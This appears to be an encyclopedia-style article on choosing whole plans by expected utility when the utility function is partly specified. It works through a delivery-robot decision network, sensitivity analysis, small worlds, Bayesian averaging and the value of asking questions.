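# Maximising expected utility over whole plans when the utility function is only partly specified

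## One-off decisions, macro-actions and the expected-utility rule

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics, philosophy and artificial intelligence, of how to choose when the outcomes are uncertain. The decision-maker assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number measuring how desirable it is, and assigns a probability to each way things might turn out. An option's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The rule is to choose an option with the highest expected utility. Johanna Thoma's survey *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat. The year is worth 200 to her if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, while staying at home is worth 100 either way. If the boat is equally likely to be seaworthy or not, the year on it has an expected utility of 110, so she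 should go.

The expected-utility rule applies to plans as well as to single acts. A plan here is a set of decisions that the agent settles together before it does anything, and a plan treated as one option is called a macro-action. To rank whole plans, an agent needs a list of them, along with a probability and a utility for each outcome. But a machine that acts on somebody's behalf may well have a utility function that is only partly specified, because a value was never measured or a concern was never mentioned. Researchers who study decisions disagree about what an agent should do with such a function. The method with every number filled in comes first here, because that makes it easier to see how missing information affects the calculation.

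### Several decisions, one choice

David Poole and Alan Mackworth teach the method with a delivery robot in their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (2023). The robot has to reach the mail room. The short route passes a staircase, where the robot may slip off course and fall, while the long route is slower but much safer. The robot can also put on pads, which add weight and make an accident less severe but no less likely.

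The robot has two decision variables, Which_way and Wear_pads. A decision variable is like a random variable, but it has no probability distribution because the agent chooses its value. Accident is a random variable, which the robot doesn't directly control. A possible world assigns a value to every decision variable and random variable. Each of the three variables here has two possible values, so there are eight worlds. The utilities below are Poole and Mackworth's. The descriptions follow *Decision Theory*, a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia that uses the same example.

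| World | Way | Pads | Accident | What happens | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w0 | short | yes | yes | moderate damage | 35 |
| w1 | short | yes | no | arrives quickly, with extra weight | 95 |
| w2 | long | yes | yes | moderate damage, low energy | 30 |
| w3 | long | yes | no | arrives slowly, with extra weight | 75 |
| w4 | short | no | yes | severe damage | 3 |
| w5 | short | no | no | arrives quickly | 100 |
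| w6 | long | no | yes | severe damage, low energy | 0 |
| w7 | long | no | no | arrives slowly | 80 |

In a one-off decision, the agent sets all its decision variables at once, with no observation in between. The section "Whether a whole plan can be chosen as one act" covers choices that depend on what the agent sees along the way. Because the variables are set together, one composite variable, D, can replace them, with the cross product of their domains as its domain. For the robot, that domain has four members: pads and short, pads and long, no pads and short, no pads and long. The domain grows quickly as decisions are added, and twenty yes-or-no decisions make 1,048,576 plans.

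Settling each decision separately avoids the growth but can miss the best plan, as a practice exercise from the same course, UBC's *Solutions to Single-Stage Decision Networks*, shows. A cyclist chooses between fast road tyres, with a 40% chance of a flat, and thick tyres, with a 10% chance, and also chooses whether to carry tools. With the exercise's utilities, road tyres with tools have an expected utility of 65. Changing only the tyres lowers this to 62.5, and changing only the decision to carry tools lowers it to 60, so someone who reconsiders one decision at a time keeps this plan. The best plan, thick tyres without tools, has an expected utility of 67.5, but reaching it without first moving to a worse plan requires changing both decisions together.

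### The rule and what it assumes

Poole and Mackworth rest the method on three assumptions. The agent knows what actions it can carry out. A probability distribution over outcomes describes the effect of each action. And utilities of outcomes express the agent's preferences. Given all three, the expected utility of a plan d is

$$E(u \mid D=d) = \sum_{\omega:\, D(\omega)=d} u(\omega)\, P(\omega)$$

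where the sum runs over the worlds ω in which the composite variable D has the value d, u(ω) is the utility of such a world and P(ω) its probability. An optimal decision is a d for which this sum is at its maximum. Each of the robot's four plans picks out two worlds, one with an accident and one without, and the probabilities within each pair add up to 1.

So P(ω) is a probability given the plan, and the UBC slides write it as P(ω | D = d). Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, as Thoma explains, instead weights outcomes by the unconditional probabilities of states of the world, which works only if the modeller describes the states so that no act makes any of them more or less likely. "There is an accident" would not qualify as a state, because an accident is less likely if the robot goes the long way. A Savage-style model of the robot would need states that specify both whether it would fall if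 it went the short way and whether it would fall if it went the long way. Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory uses probabilities conditional on the act, so the model can keep the single variable Accident. Decision theorists have long disputed whether to read such probabilities causally or as evidence, but the choice makes no difference for the robot, because going the long way itself lowers the risk.

### Reading a utility off a gamble

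Averaging numbers like 35 and 95 makes sense only if the numbers have a meaning that averaging preserves. The usual way to give them one is the standard gamble. The best world, w5, gets a utility of 100, and the worst, w6, gets 0. Any other world gets a utility of 100p, where p is the probability at which the person whose preferences count is indifferent between having that world for certain and taking a gamble that yields w5 with probability p and w6 otherwise. Poole and Mackworth's value of 35 for w0 therefore means that a padded fall on the short way is as good as a gamble with a 35% chance of the best world and a 65% chance of the worst.

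Six axioms guarantee that this procedure works, and Poole and Mackworth's section *Preferences and Utility* sets them out:

- Completeness: of any two outcomes, the agent finds at least one as good as the other.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Monotonicity: a larger chance of the better of two outcomes is better than a smaller one.
- Decomposability: only the final probabilities matter, however many stages the gamble has.
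- Continuity: for any outcome ranked between two others, some gamble over those two is exactly as good as it.
- Substitutability: swapping in an outcome that is no worse never makes a gamble worse.

The robot example illustrates the proof. Going the short way with pads gives a 0.2 chance of w0 and a 0.8 chance of w1. w0 is equivalent to a gamble with a 0.35 chance of the best world, w5, and w1 to one with a 0.95 chance of it, with the worst world as the alternative in both. If we substitute these gambles for w0 and w1, the plan is equivalent to a single gamble with a 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.83 chance of the best world and a 0.17 chance of the worst. Its expected utility is therefore 83 on the scale of 100. Maximising expected utility means picking the plan that is equivalent to the largest chance of the best world.

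The choice of 0 and 100 for the two ends was arbitrary. Any function a + bu, with b positive, represents the same preferences, because its expected value is a plus b times the expected value of u, which leaves the order of the plans unchanged. Doubling every utility in the table and subtracting 50 moves the best plan from 83 to 116, and it remains the best. Thoma notes that such a change preserves the ratios between differences of utility. It does not preserve a statement like "w7 is 80 and so more than twice as good as w0", because moving the zero point changes the ratio between the two utilities.

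Larger changes to the utilities can reverse the advice. If we square each utility and divide by 100, which is an increasing transform, all eight worlds keep their order, with w5 still at 100 and w6 still at 0. But the short way with pads now has an expected utility of about 74.7 and the short way without pads about 80.0, so the advice flips. Choosing a plan therefore requires the right spacing between utilities as well as the right order. This is a problem for the easiest way of getting the numbers, which is to ask people to rate outcomes directly from 0 to 100. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, point out that such ratings could be any increasing transform of the utilities that the expected-utility rule requires.

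The standard gamble has a sound theoretical basis. Wakker and Deneffe say it gives exact utilities if the person maximises expected utility and makes no errors in answering, but real people tend not to meet that condition. Farquhar (1982), in *Utility Assessment Methods*, reports an experiment in which many people preferred 45 dollars for certain to an even chance of 100 dollars, and also preferred a 5% chance of 100 dollars to a 10% chance of 45. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference implies that 45 dollars has more than half the utility of 100, and the second implies that it has less. Most of the respondents who learned of the conflict were mildly embarrassed, but very few wanted to change their answers. People appear to overvalue certainty, and every standard gamble compares a certain outcome with a risky one, so an entry like 35 is less exact than it looks. Farquhar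 adds that answers may also drift when the two ends of the scale are very far apart, as a perfect delivery and a wrecked robot arguably are.

### The network and the elimination of variables

A decision tree can represent the robot's problem with a leaf for each world, but it becomes unwieldy with more than a handful of variables. An influence diagram is more compact. Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced influence diagrams in a 1981 technical report. According to Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, the report had never appeared in the archival literature until the journal *Decision Analysis* printed it in 2005. The first way to solve an influence diagram was to unfold it into a decision tree. Jensen, Jensen and Dittmer, in *From Influence Diagrams to Junction Trees* (1994), credit Ross Shachter with a 1986 method that works directly on the diagram, removing its nodes one by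 one.

Poole and Mackworth's single-stage decision network represents one-off decisions. Rectangles are decision nodes, one for each decision variable. Ovals are chance nodes, one for each random variable, and each has a table of its probabilities given the values of its parents, the nodes whose arrows lead into it. A single diamond is the utility node, and its parents are the variables on which the utility depends. The robot's network has an arrow from Which_way to Accident, and arrows from Which_way, Wear_pads and Accident to the diamond. Pads do not prevent falls, so there is no arrow from Wear_pads to Accident, which keeps Accident's probability table small.

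| Way | Probability of an accident | Probability of no accident |
|---|---|---|
| short | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| long | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Variable elimination turns this table and the table of utilities into a ranking of plans. The algorithm first prunes every node that is not an ancestor of the utility node, meaning that no chain of arrows leads from it to the diamond. It would prune a node for the parcel's colour if nothing the person cares about depended on it. It keeps all three variables in the robot's network.

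The next step uses two factors, which are tables of numbers indexed by variables. One gives the probability of Accident given Which_way, and the other gives the utility given all three variables. Because both include Accident, the algorithm multiplies them row by row. For the short way with pads, the products are 0.2 × 35 = 7 and 0.8 × 95 = 76. The algorithm then sums out Accident by adding the rows that differ only in whether an accident happens, which reduces eight rows to four.

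| Pads | Way | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | short | 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 95 | 83 |
| no | short | 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 100 | 80.6 |
| no | long | 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 80 | 79.2 |
| yes | long | 0.01 × 30 + 0.99 × 75 | 74.55 |

The last step finds the largest number in the remaining factor, 83, and returns the corresponding plan, which is to take the short way with pads. Textbooks call the result a policy, which generally means a rule that gives a choice for each thing the agent may observe, but here the agent observes nothing, so the policy is just the choice. If a decision variable had dropped out of the final factor, the agent could give it any value.

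Whether pads are worth wearing depends on the route. They raise expected utility by 2.4 points on the short way but lower it by 4.65 on the long way, where accidents are so rare that the robot would almost always carry the extra weight needlessly. The best plan beats the third-best by only 3.8 points, on a scale where the utilities of individual worlds range from 0 to 100.

Another way to run the same calculation connects it back to the gambles. Zhang, in *Probabilistic Inference in Influence Diagrams* (1998), describes Gregory Cooper's trick of converting the utility node into a random variable with two values, success and failure, where the probability of success is the utility divided by its maximum. Each decision also becomes a random variable, with equal probabilities for its options. The best plan is then the most probable one given success. For the robot, the short way with pads has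 a probability of about 26.2% given success, and the short way without pads about 25.4%. The conversion requires non-negative utilities. If some are negative, one can first add a constant to all of them, which Zhang notes leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

### One entry left open

Suppose now that the designer knows only that the utility of w0, a padded fall on the short way, lies between 10 and 50. Every other number in the two tables stays the same. The person the robot serves would prefer the padded fall to a 10% chance of the best world, but would prefer a 50% chance of the best world to the padded fall. Their preference is unknown for chances between 10% and 50%. Farquhar describes a bounding technique that gives upper and lower limits like these on the point of indifference, instead of the point itself.

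The doubt is plausible even for a robot in a classroom example. An early slide in the UBC lecture gives w0 a utility of 18 and includes a question for students about whether the utility function is reasonable. Later slides use 35.

If x is the unknown utility of w0, the short way with pads is worth 0.2x + 76, which ranges from 78 at x = 10 to 86 at x = 50. The other three plans never lead to w0, so their values stay at 80.6, 79.2 and 74.55. The short way without pads is worth 80.6, so the robot should take the pads if x is greater than 23 and leave them behind if x is less than 23, as it is with the lecture's value of 18. The value of x affects only whether the robot should take the pads, not which route it should choose, because both long plans are worth less than the 80.6 it can always get by going the short way without pads.

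Solving a decision network when only bounds on its numbers are known is an old idea. *Decision Making with Interval Influence Diagrams* gives rules for removing a node when both the values and the probabilities are intervals. To find the upper limit on an option's value, the method assigns the best outcome as much probability as the bounds permit and the other outcomes as little. When the robot's probabilities are known exactly, the method reduces to the sum above and gives the same range, 78 to 86.

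The other seven utilities determine the eighth only if one makes further assumptions about the function. Many applied models use additive utility, in which each variable contributes its own amount whatever the values of the others. In the table, pads lower utility by 5 points when there is no accident, so an additive model would put w0 at 3 − 5 = −2, below the worst world. This is absurd because pads are a benefit in an accident. A weaker assumption, that pads are worth as much in a fall on the short way as in a fall on the long way, gives 3 + 30 = 33, which is close to the textbook's figure. But this is still an assumption about this person's preferences that the axioms do not supply. Poole and Mackworth state explicitly that rationality puts no conditions on what the utility function looks like.

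### Three kinds of gap

An unknown value, like the one for w0, is the mildest gap a utility function can have. The model includes the world, and the agent knows which number is missing and how much it could affect the decision. The completeness axiom implies that this number exists, but it may not. Someone may have no settled view of how a padded fall compares with a 30% chance of a perfect delivery, in which case "between 10 and 50" describes the preferences themselves rather than ignorance of them. The calculation looks the same in both cases, but the right response may differ.

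A missing attribute is harder to notice. An attribute is an aspect of the world that the person cares about, and it is missing when the utility function leaves it out. Suppose other people use the stairs and the robot's owner minds when it gets in their way. No node in the network represents this, so w1 covers two situations that the owner values differently, and 95 cannot be right for both. Thoma cites the philosopher James Joyce's test for this fault: an outcome is underspecified if the presence or absence of some circumstance would make a strict difference to the agent's preference. Elimination still runs on the underspecified model and returns 83, without any sign of the problem. As an invented example, suppose the robot holds people up on half of its trips by the short way, and each time the outcome is 10 points worse than its value in the table. Both short plans then lose 5 points,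 falling to 78 and 75.6, and the long way without pads wins at 79.2.

An unlisted option or outcome is a gap in the model on which the utility function is defined. If the building has a lift and the designer forgot it, Which_way has no value for it. The composite variable takes its plans from the product of the listed domains, so the agent never compares a plan that uses the lift. If the robot might fall onto someone, the two values of Accident do not distinguish that from an ordinary fall. The listed worlds already account for all the probability, so none is left for a further kind of result. The agent has no representation of the lift at all, which is different from thinking the lift unlikely to work. This condition is called unawareness and is discussed further under "Options and consequences that nobody listed in advance".

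The gaps also violate different assumptions among Poole and Mackworth's three. If an option is unlisted, the agent does not know all its actions, and if an outcome is unlisted, the distribution over outcomes is wrong. Unknown values and missing attributes break only the assumption about utilities. Every practical model has gaps of some sort, since nobody can write down everything that might matter. Savage called a model that includes everything relevant a grand world, and the simplified models people use small worlds. According to Thoma, Joyce holds that using a small world is rational to the extent that one has good reason to believe the grand world would lead to the same choice. An agent can sometimes check something close to this by arithmetic when a value is unknown, as with the choice of route above, but it cannot do so for an attribute or option that is absent from the model.

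When someone points out something the agent could not represent, the designer can add it to the model, but this introduces a set of unknown utilities. If the designer learns about the lift, Which_way gets a third value, the robot has six plans instead of four, and the table gains four new worlds that need utilities. Adding the people on the stairs to the original model would instead turn its eight worlds into sixteen.

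## Complete the utility function first, then maximise

Decision analysts, who help people apply expected utility theory to real choices, fill in the utility function before they choose. A designer who kept adding concerns to the model would never finish finding utilities for them. In the best version of this view, analysts stop as soon as the utilities are good enough to make the choice at hand.

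Lawrence Phillips calls a model that meets this standard "requisite", which *A theory of requisite decision models* (Phillips, 1984) defines as having form and content sufficient to solve a particular problem. His first published case, retold in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* (Phillips, 2025), shows that a model can be requisite even when people disagree about its inputs. The managing director of a British manufacturer wanted a safer design for a product that brought in 70% of the company's revenue and had nearly killed a user. The board had rejected any change for 11 months. Phillips drew up a decision tree with 20 paths for the new design and 30 for the old, and the new design came out ahead. Board members disputed several of the probabilities and financial values, so the meeting reran the calculation with their figures. The old product would have come out ahead only if three changes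 were made together, and no member believed all three. The board approved the new design that day, although its members still disagreed about the numbers.

Analysts can also argue that leaving a utility blank does not avoid judging what the outcome is worth. If the delivery robot takes the short way with pads, whoever sent it has acted as though a padded fall is worth at least 23. Poole and Mackworth defend the completeness axiom by arguing that an agent has to act, and that by acting it prefers one outcome to another, at least implicitly. An analyst would rather explicitly ask the person whose preferences count what the outcome is worth.

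### Cutting down the number of questions

A standard gamble for every world soon becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no attributes already give 1,024 worlds. Analysts therefore assume that the utility function has some structure. The most common assumption is additive utility:

$$u(x_1,\ldots,x_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i v_i(x_i)$$

Here v_i scores attribute i from 0 at its worst value to 1 at its best, and the weights λ_i add up to 1. If we treat the robot's way, pads and accident as three attributes, each has only two values, so we don't need to ask any questions to find the scores. We need to find only two of the weights, because they determine the third.

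This formula depends on a strong condition. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) states that the person must be indifferent between any two gambles that give each attribute the same probabilities, however the gambles combine the attributes. The robot's table fails this test. On the short way, a coin toss between a padded fall and an unpadded safe trip gives the same chances of pads and of an accident as a toss between a padded safe trip and an unpadded fall. But with the table's utilities, the first toss is worth 67.5 and the second 49, because pads are much more useful in a fall than on a safe trip.

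Poole and Mackworth call two features complements if each is worth more when the other is present. Their example is a flight and a hotel booking for the same day. Having both has a utility of 100, having neither has a utility of 20, and having only one has a utility of at most 10. Pads and a fall are also complements. An additive utility function would give pads the same value with or without a fall, so the robot would either always or never wear them, whatever the risk of falling.

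Generalised additive utility, usually shortened to GAI, adds up terms for groups of attributes, and the groups may overlap. A natural choice for the robot is

$$u(\text{pads},\text{way},\text{accident})=u_1(\text{pads},\text{accident})+u_2(\text{way},\text{accident})$$

The person now has to be indifferent only between gambles that give each group the same joint probabilities. Peter Fishburn proved that this condition holds exactly when the utility function has such a form. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) connects these models to graphs by showing that an undirected graph can represent every case of conditional additive independence, in which attributes contribute separately once the values of certain others are fixed. The robot's graph would link pads to accident and accident to way, but not pads to way.

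With this structure, the designer can work out the open entry from three others:

$$u(w_0)=u(w_2)+u(w_4)-u(w_6)$$

GAI is therefore the assumption behind the earlier estimate of 33, which leads to the same plan as the textbook's 35.

The table below gives the number of utilities or weights left to elicit once the best and worst worlds are fixed at 100 and 0. The GAI count for ten attributes assumes a chain in which each attribute interacts only with its neighbours.

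| Form of the utility function | Robot, three attributes | Ten yes-or-no attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | 6 | 1,022 |
| Generalised additive | 4 | 18 |
| Additive | 2 | 9 |

The questions can also involve fewer attributes. Braziunas and Boutilier note in a related paper, *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012), that people have trouble weighing more than five or six attributes at once. In the ten-attribute chain, a question about two neighbours in the middle need only hold fixed the one attribute on each side of them and can ignore the other six.

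GAI makes the questions harder to word. Adding 20 points to u₁ whenever there is an accident and taking 20 from u₂ in the same cases would leave every world's utility unchanged, so it makes no sense to ask how good a padded fall is "apart from the route". The analyst must first set the neighbouring attributes at agreed reference levels, and must still ask about two complete outcomes per group to put all the groups on one scale. Braziunas and Boutilier tried their method on a product-configuration problem with 26 variables and found it fast enough for interactive use.

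### How far the numbers can move

Sensitivity analysis means varying a model's inputs to see whether the best option changes. For the robot, we can change one number at a time and keep the others at Poole and Mackworth's values.

| Number | Value in the model | The short way with pads stays best if it is |
|---|---|---|
| w0: padded fall, short way | 35 | above 23 |
| w1: padded safe trip, short way | 95 | above 92 |
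| w2: padded fall, long way | 30 | anything from 0 to 100 |
| w3: padded safe trip, long way | 75 | below about 83.5 |
| w4: unpadded fall, short way | 3 | below 15 |
| w7: unpadded safe trip, long way | 80 | below about 83.8 |
| Chance of an accident, short way | 0.2 | between about 0.135 and 0.263 |
| Chance of an accident, long way | 0.01 | anything from 0 to 1 |

The range for the short way's accident probability, q, comes from comparing three plans. With pads, the short way is worth 95 − 60q. Without pads, it is worth 100 − 97q, which is lower once q exceeds 5/37, or about 0.135. The long way without pads is worth 79.2 whatever q is, and it is the best of the three when q exceeds 15.8/60, or about 0.263.

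So some gaps do not matter, and nobody needs to ask about w2. For w0, which the designer could place only between 10 and 50, one yes-or-no question is enough: would the owner prefer a padded fall for certain to a gamble with a 23% chance of the best world and a 77% chance of the worst? Braziunas and Boutilier build their elicitation from such questions, which bound a utility without measuring it. They consider complete elicitation burdensome and, in most cases, unnecessary for an optimal decision. When the answers so far do not determine the best choice, they use minimax regret, described in "Keep a set of utility functions and choose robustly".

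The table also shows that the designer should take more care over the utility of w1. Poole and Mackworth set it at 95 because w1 is only slightly worse than the best world, but the plan depends on that difference being less than 8 points. Farquhar reported that people tend to overvalue certainty in standard gambles, which could push the utilities of both w0 and w1 too high. The 12-point margin on w0 can absorb a fair amount of error, but the margin on w1 is only 3 points.

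Changing one number at a time can also make a plan look more robust than it is. The short way with pads stays best if only w0 changes, to 25, or if only the accident probability changes, to 0.15. If both change, it is worth 84.5, and the short way without pads is better at 85.45. Pads improve the short way when q(x + 2) is greater than 5, where q is the accident probability and x is the utility of w0. If x is below about 21.3, the short way with pads is never the best plan, because any accident probability high enough to justify pads makes the long way better still. Phillips's board avoided this mistake by testing its members' objections in combination.

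### Numerical utilities in robot planning

Early robot planners mostly worked with symbols. They searched for a sequence of actions that would reach a goal and had only crude ways of ranking the sequences they found. Feldman and Sproull (1977), in *Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II*, argued for giving planners numerical utilities. They used a standard puzzle in which a monkey must push a box under some bananas and climb on it to eat.

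In their version, eating is worth 200 points, minus 5 for the act itself, 20 for climbing, 1 per unit of distance walked and 10 per unit the box is pushed. Any of the four boxes might be cardboard and collapse. With the best-placed box, the plan is worth 126 if the box is wooden and −69 if it is cardboard and the monkey gives up. If the box has an 80% chance of being wooden, the plan's expected utility is 87, compared with 0 for not trying.

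The planner can use the same numbers to decide whether to gather information. If the monkey walks over and thumps the box to learn what it is made of, the test takes 10 points off the utility, but the plan's value still rises from 87 to 88. Feldman and Sproull add that such a small difference may be insignificant given the errors in the model. A visual test from a distance, which takes off 20 points and is right 90% of the time, lowers the plan's value to 69. In an appendix, they use sensitivity analysis to turn such results into rules. If the monkey starts within 50 units of the box, it should thump the box only when the bananas are at least 3 units from the box. At 3 units the thump breaks even, because in one case out of five it saves the monkey from pushing and climbing, an average saving of 0.2 × (30 + 20) = 10 points.

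Feldman and Sproull argue that many choices are already numerical, such as finding the cheapest or fastest option. Numbers also let a planner weigh unlike things, such as the speed and safety of flying against its price. Without them, a program needs a rule for every combination of goals and circumstances, and may have to be reprogrammed when a new alternative appears. In their view, the utility function has to cover only the values that matter within a particular problem. They concede that the model may be very hard to build, and that a simple sum of step costs cannot express an aversion to risk. They also chose all the utilities in their monkey example themselves, so it is no evidence that a designer could get such numbers from a real user.

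### Small worlds

Limiting the utility function to one problem is reasonable only if the rest of the world can safely be ignored. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (first published in 1954), Savage (1972) looked for the conditions under which it can.

Savage counts a plan as a single decision. His example is a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. "Break it into the bowl, and have toast if that spoils the omelette" is one act, chosen now. Carried far enough, this approach leaves a person with only one decision, how to live from now on. Savage associates it with the proverb "Look before you leap" and contrasts it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it".

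Savage calls the extreme version of "look before you leap" "utterly ridiculous". It would require a person to picture every possible policy for the rest of their life, in full detail and against every possible state of the world. His objection is that no human being could come close to doing this, not that the person might later regret the plan. He thinks even a picnic or a game of chess is too much to plan in this way. Yet he still builds his theory on looking before leaping. He says that crossing bridges as one comes to them means confining attention to a world so small that one can look before leaping within it. *Making decisions in large worlds* uses the proverbs to define a world as small if looking before leaping is always feasible, and large if some bridges cannot be crossed in advance.

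Outcomes in a small world look more certain than they are. Savage imagines a man called Jones choosing between a sedan, a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. But the convertible's value to Jones depends on whether he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, so "owning the convertible" is itself a gamble in the full world. Savage proved that if a small world satisfies his axioms, the utilities of its outcomes carry over correctly from the full world. The probabilities may not. They do if, for any two outcomes f and f′ and any small-world event B with a positive probability,

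$$E(f-f' \mid B)=E(f-f')$$

Learning that B has happened must not change how much better one outcome is than the other. Lotteries normally meet this condition, because the numbers drawn don't affect how useful a car would be.

An invented example with the robot shows what happens when the condition fails. Suppose half of all days are busy, and a quick delivery is worth 30 points more than a slow one on busy days but only 10 more on quiet days. A model whose only outcomes are "quick" and "slow" uses the average difference, 20. It therefore values a measure that speeds up deliveries only on busy days at 0.5 × 20 = 10 points, although the true gain is 0.5 × 30 = 15. If the measure has a drawback worth 12 points, the model wrongly rejects it. Someone who inferred probabilities from the owner's choices in this small world would conclude that 75% of days are busy, and with that false figure the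 model would choose correctly, since 0.75 × 20 = 15. The error comes from combining average utilities with a measured frequency. A robot's designer could easily make it by measuring accident rates in the building and asking the owner about utilities separately.

Savage found no way to check his condition without taking the full world "much too seriously". He thought people were unlikely to be misled in practice, but he saw the lack of a usable test as a reason for caution.

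The requirement on small worlds is weaker in Jeffrey's theory, which uses probabilities conditional on the act. According to Thoma, Joyce argues that a small world then leads to the right choice as long as the agent evaluates its coarse outcomes correctly. In the example of the people on the stairs, if every short-way entry is lowered by 5 points, so that w1 becomes 90, the original table of eight worlds leads to the right choice without an extra node. But the owner will answer 90 only if he or she thinks of the stairs during the questioning. Thoma also suggests that an agent may sensibly use a small world whose answer probably differs from the full one, if it is close enough and saves enough deliberation.

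### Revising the model

The sensitivity analysis varies only numbers that are already in the model, so nothing in its table would reveal that the people on the stairs were left out. It can, however, show how large an omission would have to be to matter. The short way with pads beats the best long plan by 3.8 points, so an unlisted drawback of the short way would change the route if it lowered utility by more than that per trip on average. An unlisted drawback of pads would need to lower utility by only 2.4 points to change the advice about them. These thresholds are useful only after somebody has raised a doubt.

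Phillips's rule for when to stop has a similar weakness. He considers a model requisite when sensitivity analysis produces no new intuitions among the people who own the problem. A group who never use the stairs could reach that point with the stairs still missing from the model. He recommends involving people with a variety of views, which makes the omission less likely.

The analyst replies that a model is never final and can be revised as problems appear. Building the model may also reveal omissions. When Phillips showed the managing director a draft of the tree, the director remembered that an earlier product launch had gone badly, and another uncertain event was added. Savage also deals with gaps by extending the model. If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelette, the two states of the egg become four states of the world. Feldman and Sproull wanted a program,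 like a good analyst, to continue working after the decision by watching how it turns out, tracking changes in the utilities and making new plans. They thought a system might even adjust its own utility parameters in response to complaints.

Phillips's cases are good evidence that this process can settle disagreements, but weaker evidence that it leads to better decisions. One client, who had £200 million to allocate, left a session saying that he now knew what to do, but Phillips writes that he never found out what the client decided.

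A robot working alone also has no colleague who remembers the last product launch. It has to wait for a complaint, and fixing a complaint about the stairs requires adding a new attribute, not just adjusting the existing parameters. Waiting is acceptable when each mistake is small and the robot makes many trips. In the stairs example, the wrong plan loses only 1.2 points a trip until the owner objects. Other omissions can do far more harm, as "What it costs to leave something out of the utility function" explains, and revision comes too late if the omission is discovered only after the robot has fallen on somebody.

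## Average over possible utility functions, and ask when it pays

A robot can take account of what its owner might want before the owner complains. Bayesians represent all uncertainty as probability, so they treat an unknown utility function like any other unknown, such as whether there will be an accident. The robot starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the utility functions its owner might have, and updates it by Bayes' theorem as evidence comes in. At any point, it can choose the plan that is best on average over the remaining possibilities, or ask the owner something first.

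### Why the average is enough

Let p(u) be the probability that u is the person's true utility function. Averaged over the possible functions, the value of a plan d is

$$\sum_u p(u)\sum_{\omega:\,D(\omega)=d}u(\omega)\,P(\omega)=\sum_{\omega:\,D(\omega)=d}\bar u(\omega)\,P(\omega),\qquad \bar u(\omega)=\sum_u p(u)\,u(\omega)$$

The two sides are equal because expected utility is linear in the utility function. Each u(ω) appears only multiplied by a probability, so we can average over functions first and then over worlds. The agent can therefore replace its distribution over utility functions with their average, ū, and calculate expected utility as usual. This works as long as the true utility function is independent of the plan and the world it leads to.

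Suppose the robot's designer thinks every value from 10 to 50 is equally likely for w0, the utility of a padded fall on the short way. The average is 30, so the short way with pads is worth 0.2 × 30 + 76 = 82. Without pads it is worth 80.6, so the robot takes the pads. It would do the same if the designer were certain that w0 was 30.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe this result as well known for Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that acts over many steps and collects a reward at each, but say it holds only if the agent cannot learn more about its reward function. So uncertainty about utilities changes how an expected-utility maximiser behaves only if the agent can respond to it, for example by asking a question or letting a person decide. The uncertainty alone does not make the agent more careful.

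### What a question is worth

Now suppose the robot can learn the true utility of w0 before it sets out. There is a 32.5% chance that the utility is below 23, in which case the robot leaves the pads behind and gets 80.6. Otherwise it takes them. The values from 23 to 50 average 36.5, which makes the plan worth 83.3. The expected utility of learning first is therefore

$$0.325\times 80.6+0.675\times 83.3\approx 82.42$$

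This is about 0.42 points more than the robot gets by acting on the average. A question is worth asking if the owner's lost time and annoyance come to less than that. If they come to a whole point, the question is worth asking only if the answer will hold for at least three trips.

The table shows how much the robot gains by asking the owner whether the utility of a padded fall is above various thresholds. Learning whether it is above or below 23 is enough to gain the full 0.42 points.

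| Threshold | Chance of "yes" | Plan after "no" | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 87.5% | leave the pads | 0.26 |
| 23 | 67.5% | leave the pads | 0.42 |
| 30 | 50% | leave the pads | 0.30 |
| 40 | 25% | take the pads | 0 |

Asking about 30 halves the range of possible values, which gives the robot more information about the number than asking about 23. But it is less useful for the decision, because after a "no" the robot leaves the pads behind even when the true value is between 23 and 30. Asking about 40 is useless, because the robot takes the pads whatever the answer.

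The gain in the table is never negative, and I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds in general, given certain assumptions. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) sets these out. The information must be free, and learning it must not change the agent's options or its utility function. The agent must also maximise expected utility and be certain that it will update by Bayes' theorem. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can do better by refusing free information, because it might be misleading. Neth adds that exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real machine could at best approximate it and should not be certain of updating correctly.

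### Choosing the questions

In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (2000), Chajewska, Koller and Parr turned this calculation into a procedure for advising patients. Their example was prenatal testing for Down's syndrome, where the tests carry a risk of miscarriage. The right choice therefore depends heavily on how a woman feels about a miscarriage and about having a child with the condition. Doctors had often used one "universal" utility function for everybody, and so recommended a test to all women over 35. The full model had 108 outcomes, far too many to ask each patient about.

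The procedure takes its prior from the utility functions of earlier patients. It finds the best strategy for the average utilities and estimates the expected loss, which is how much worse that strategy is, on average, than the one that would be best for this patient. For the delivery robot, the expected loss is the same 0.42 points as before. If the loss is below a chosen threshold, the procedure stops and recommends the strategy. If not, it asks the question with the highest value of information, updates on the answer and starts again.

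Each question is a standard gamble at a single probability, which could in principle take any value. Chajewska and colleagues proved that the most valuable question always lies at a point where two strategies tie, as they do at 23 for the robot. They also proved that the number of strategies that are best for some value of a given utility is at most the number of nodes in the decision tree, so the search stays manageable.

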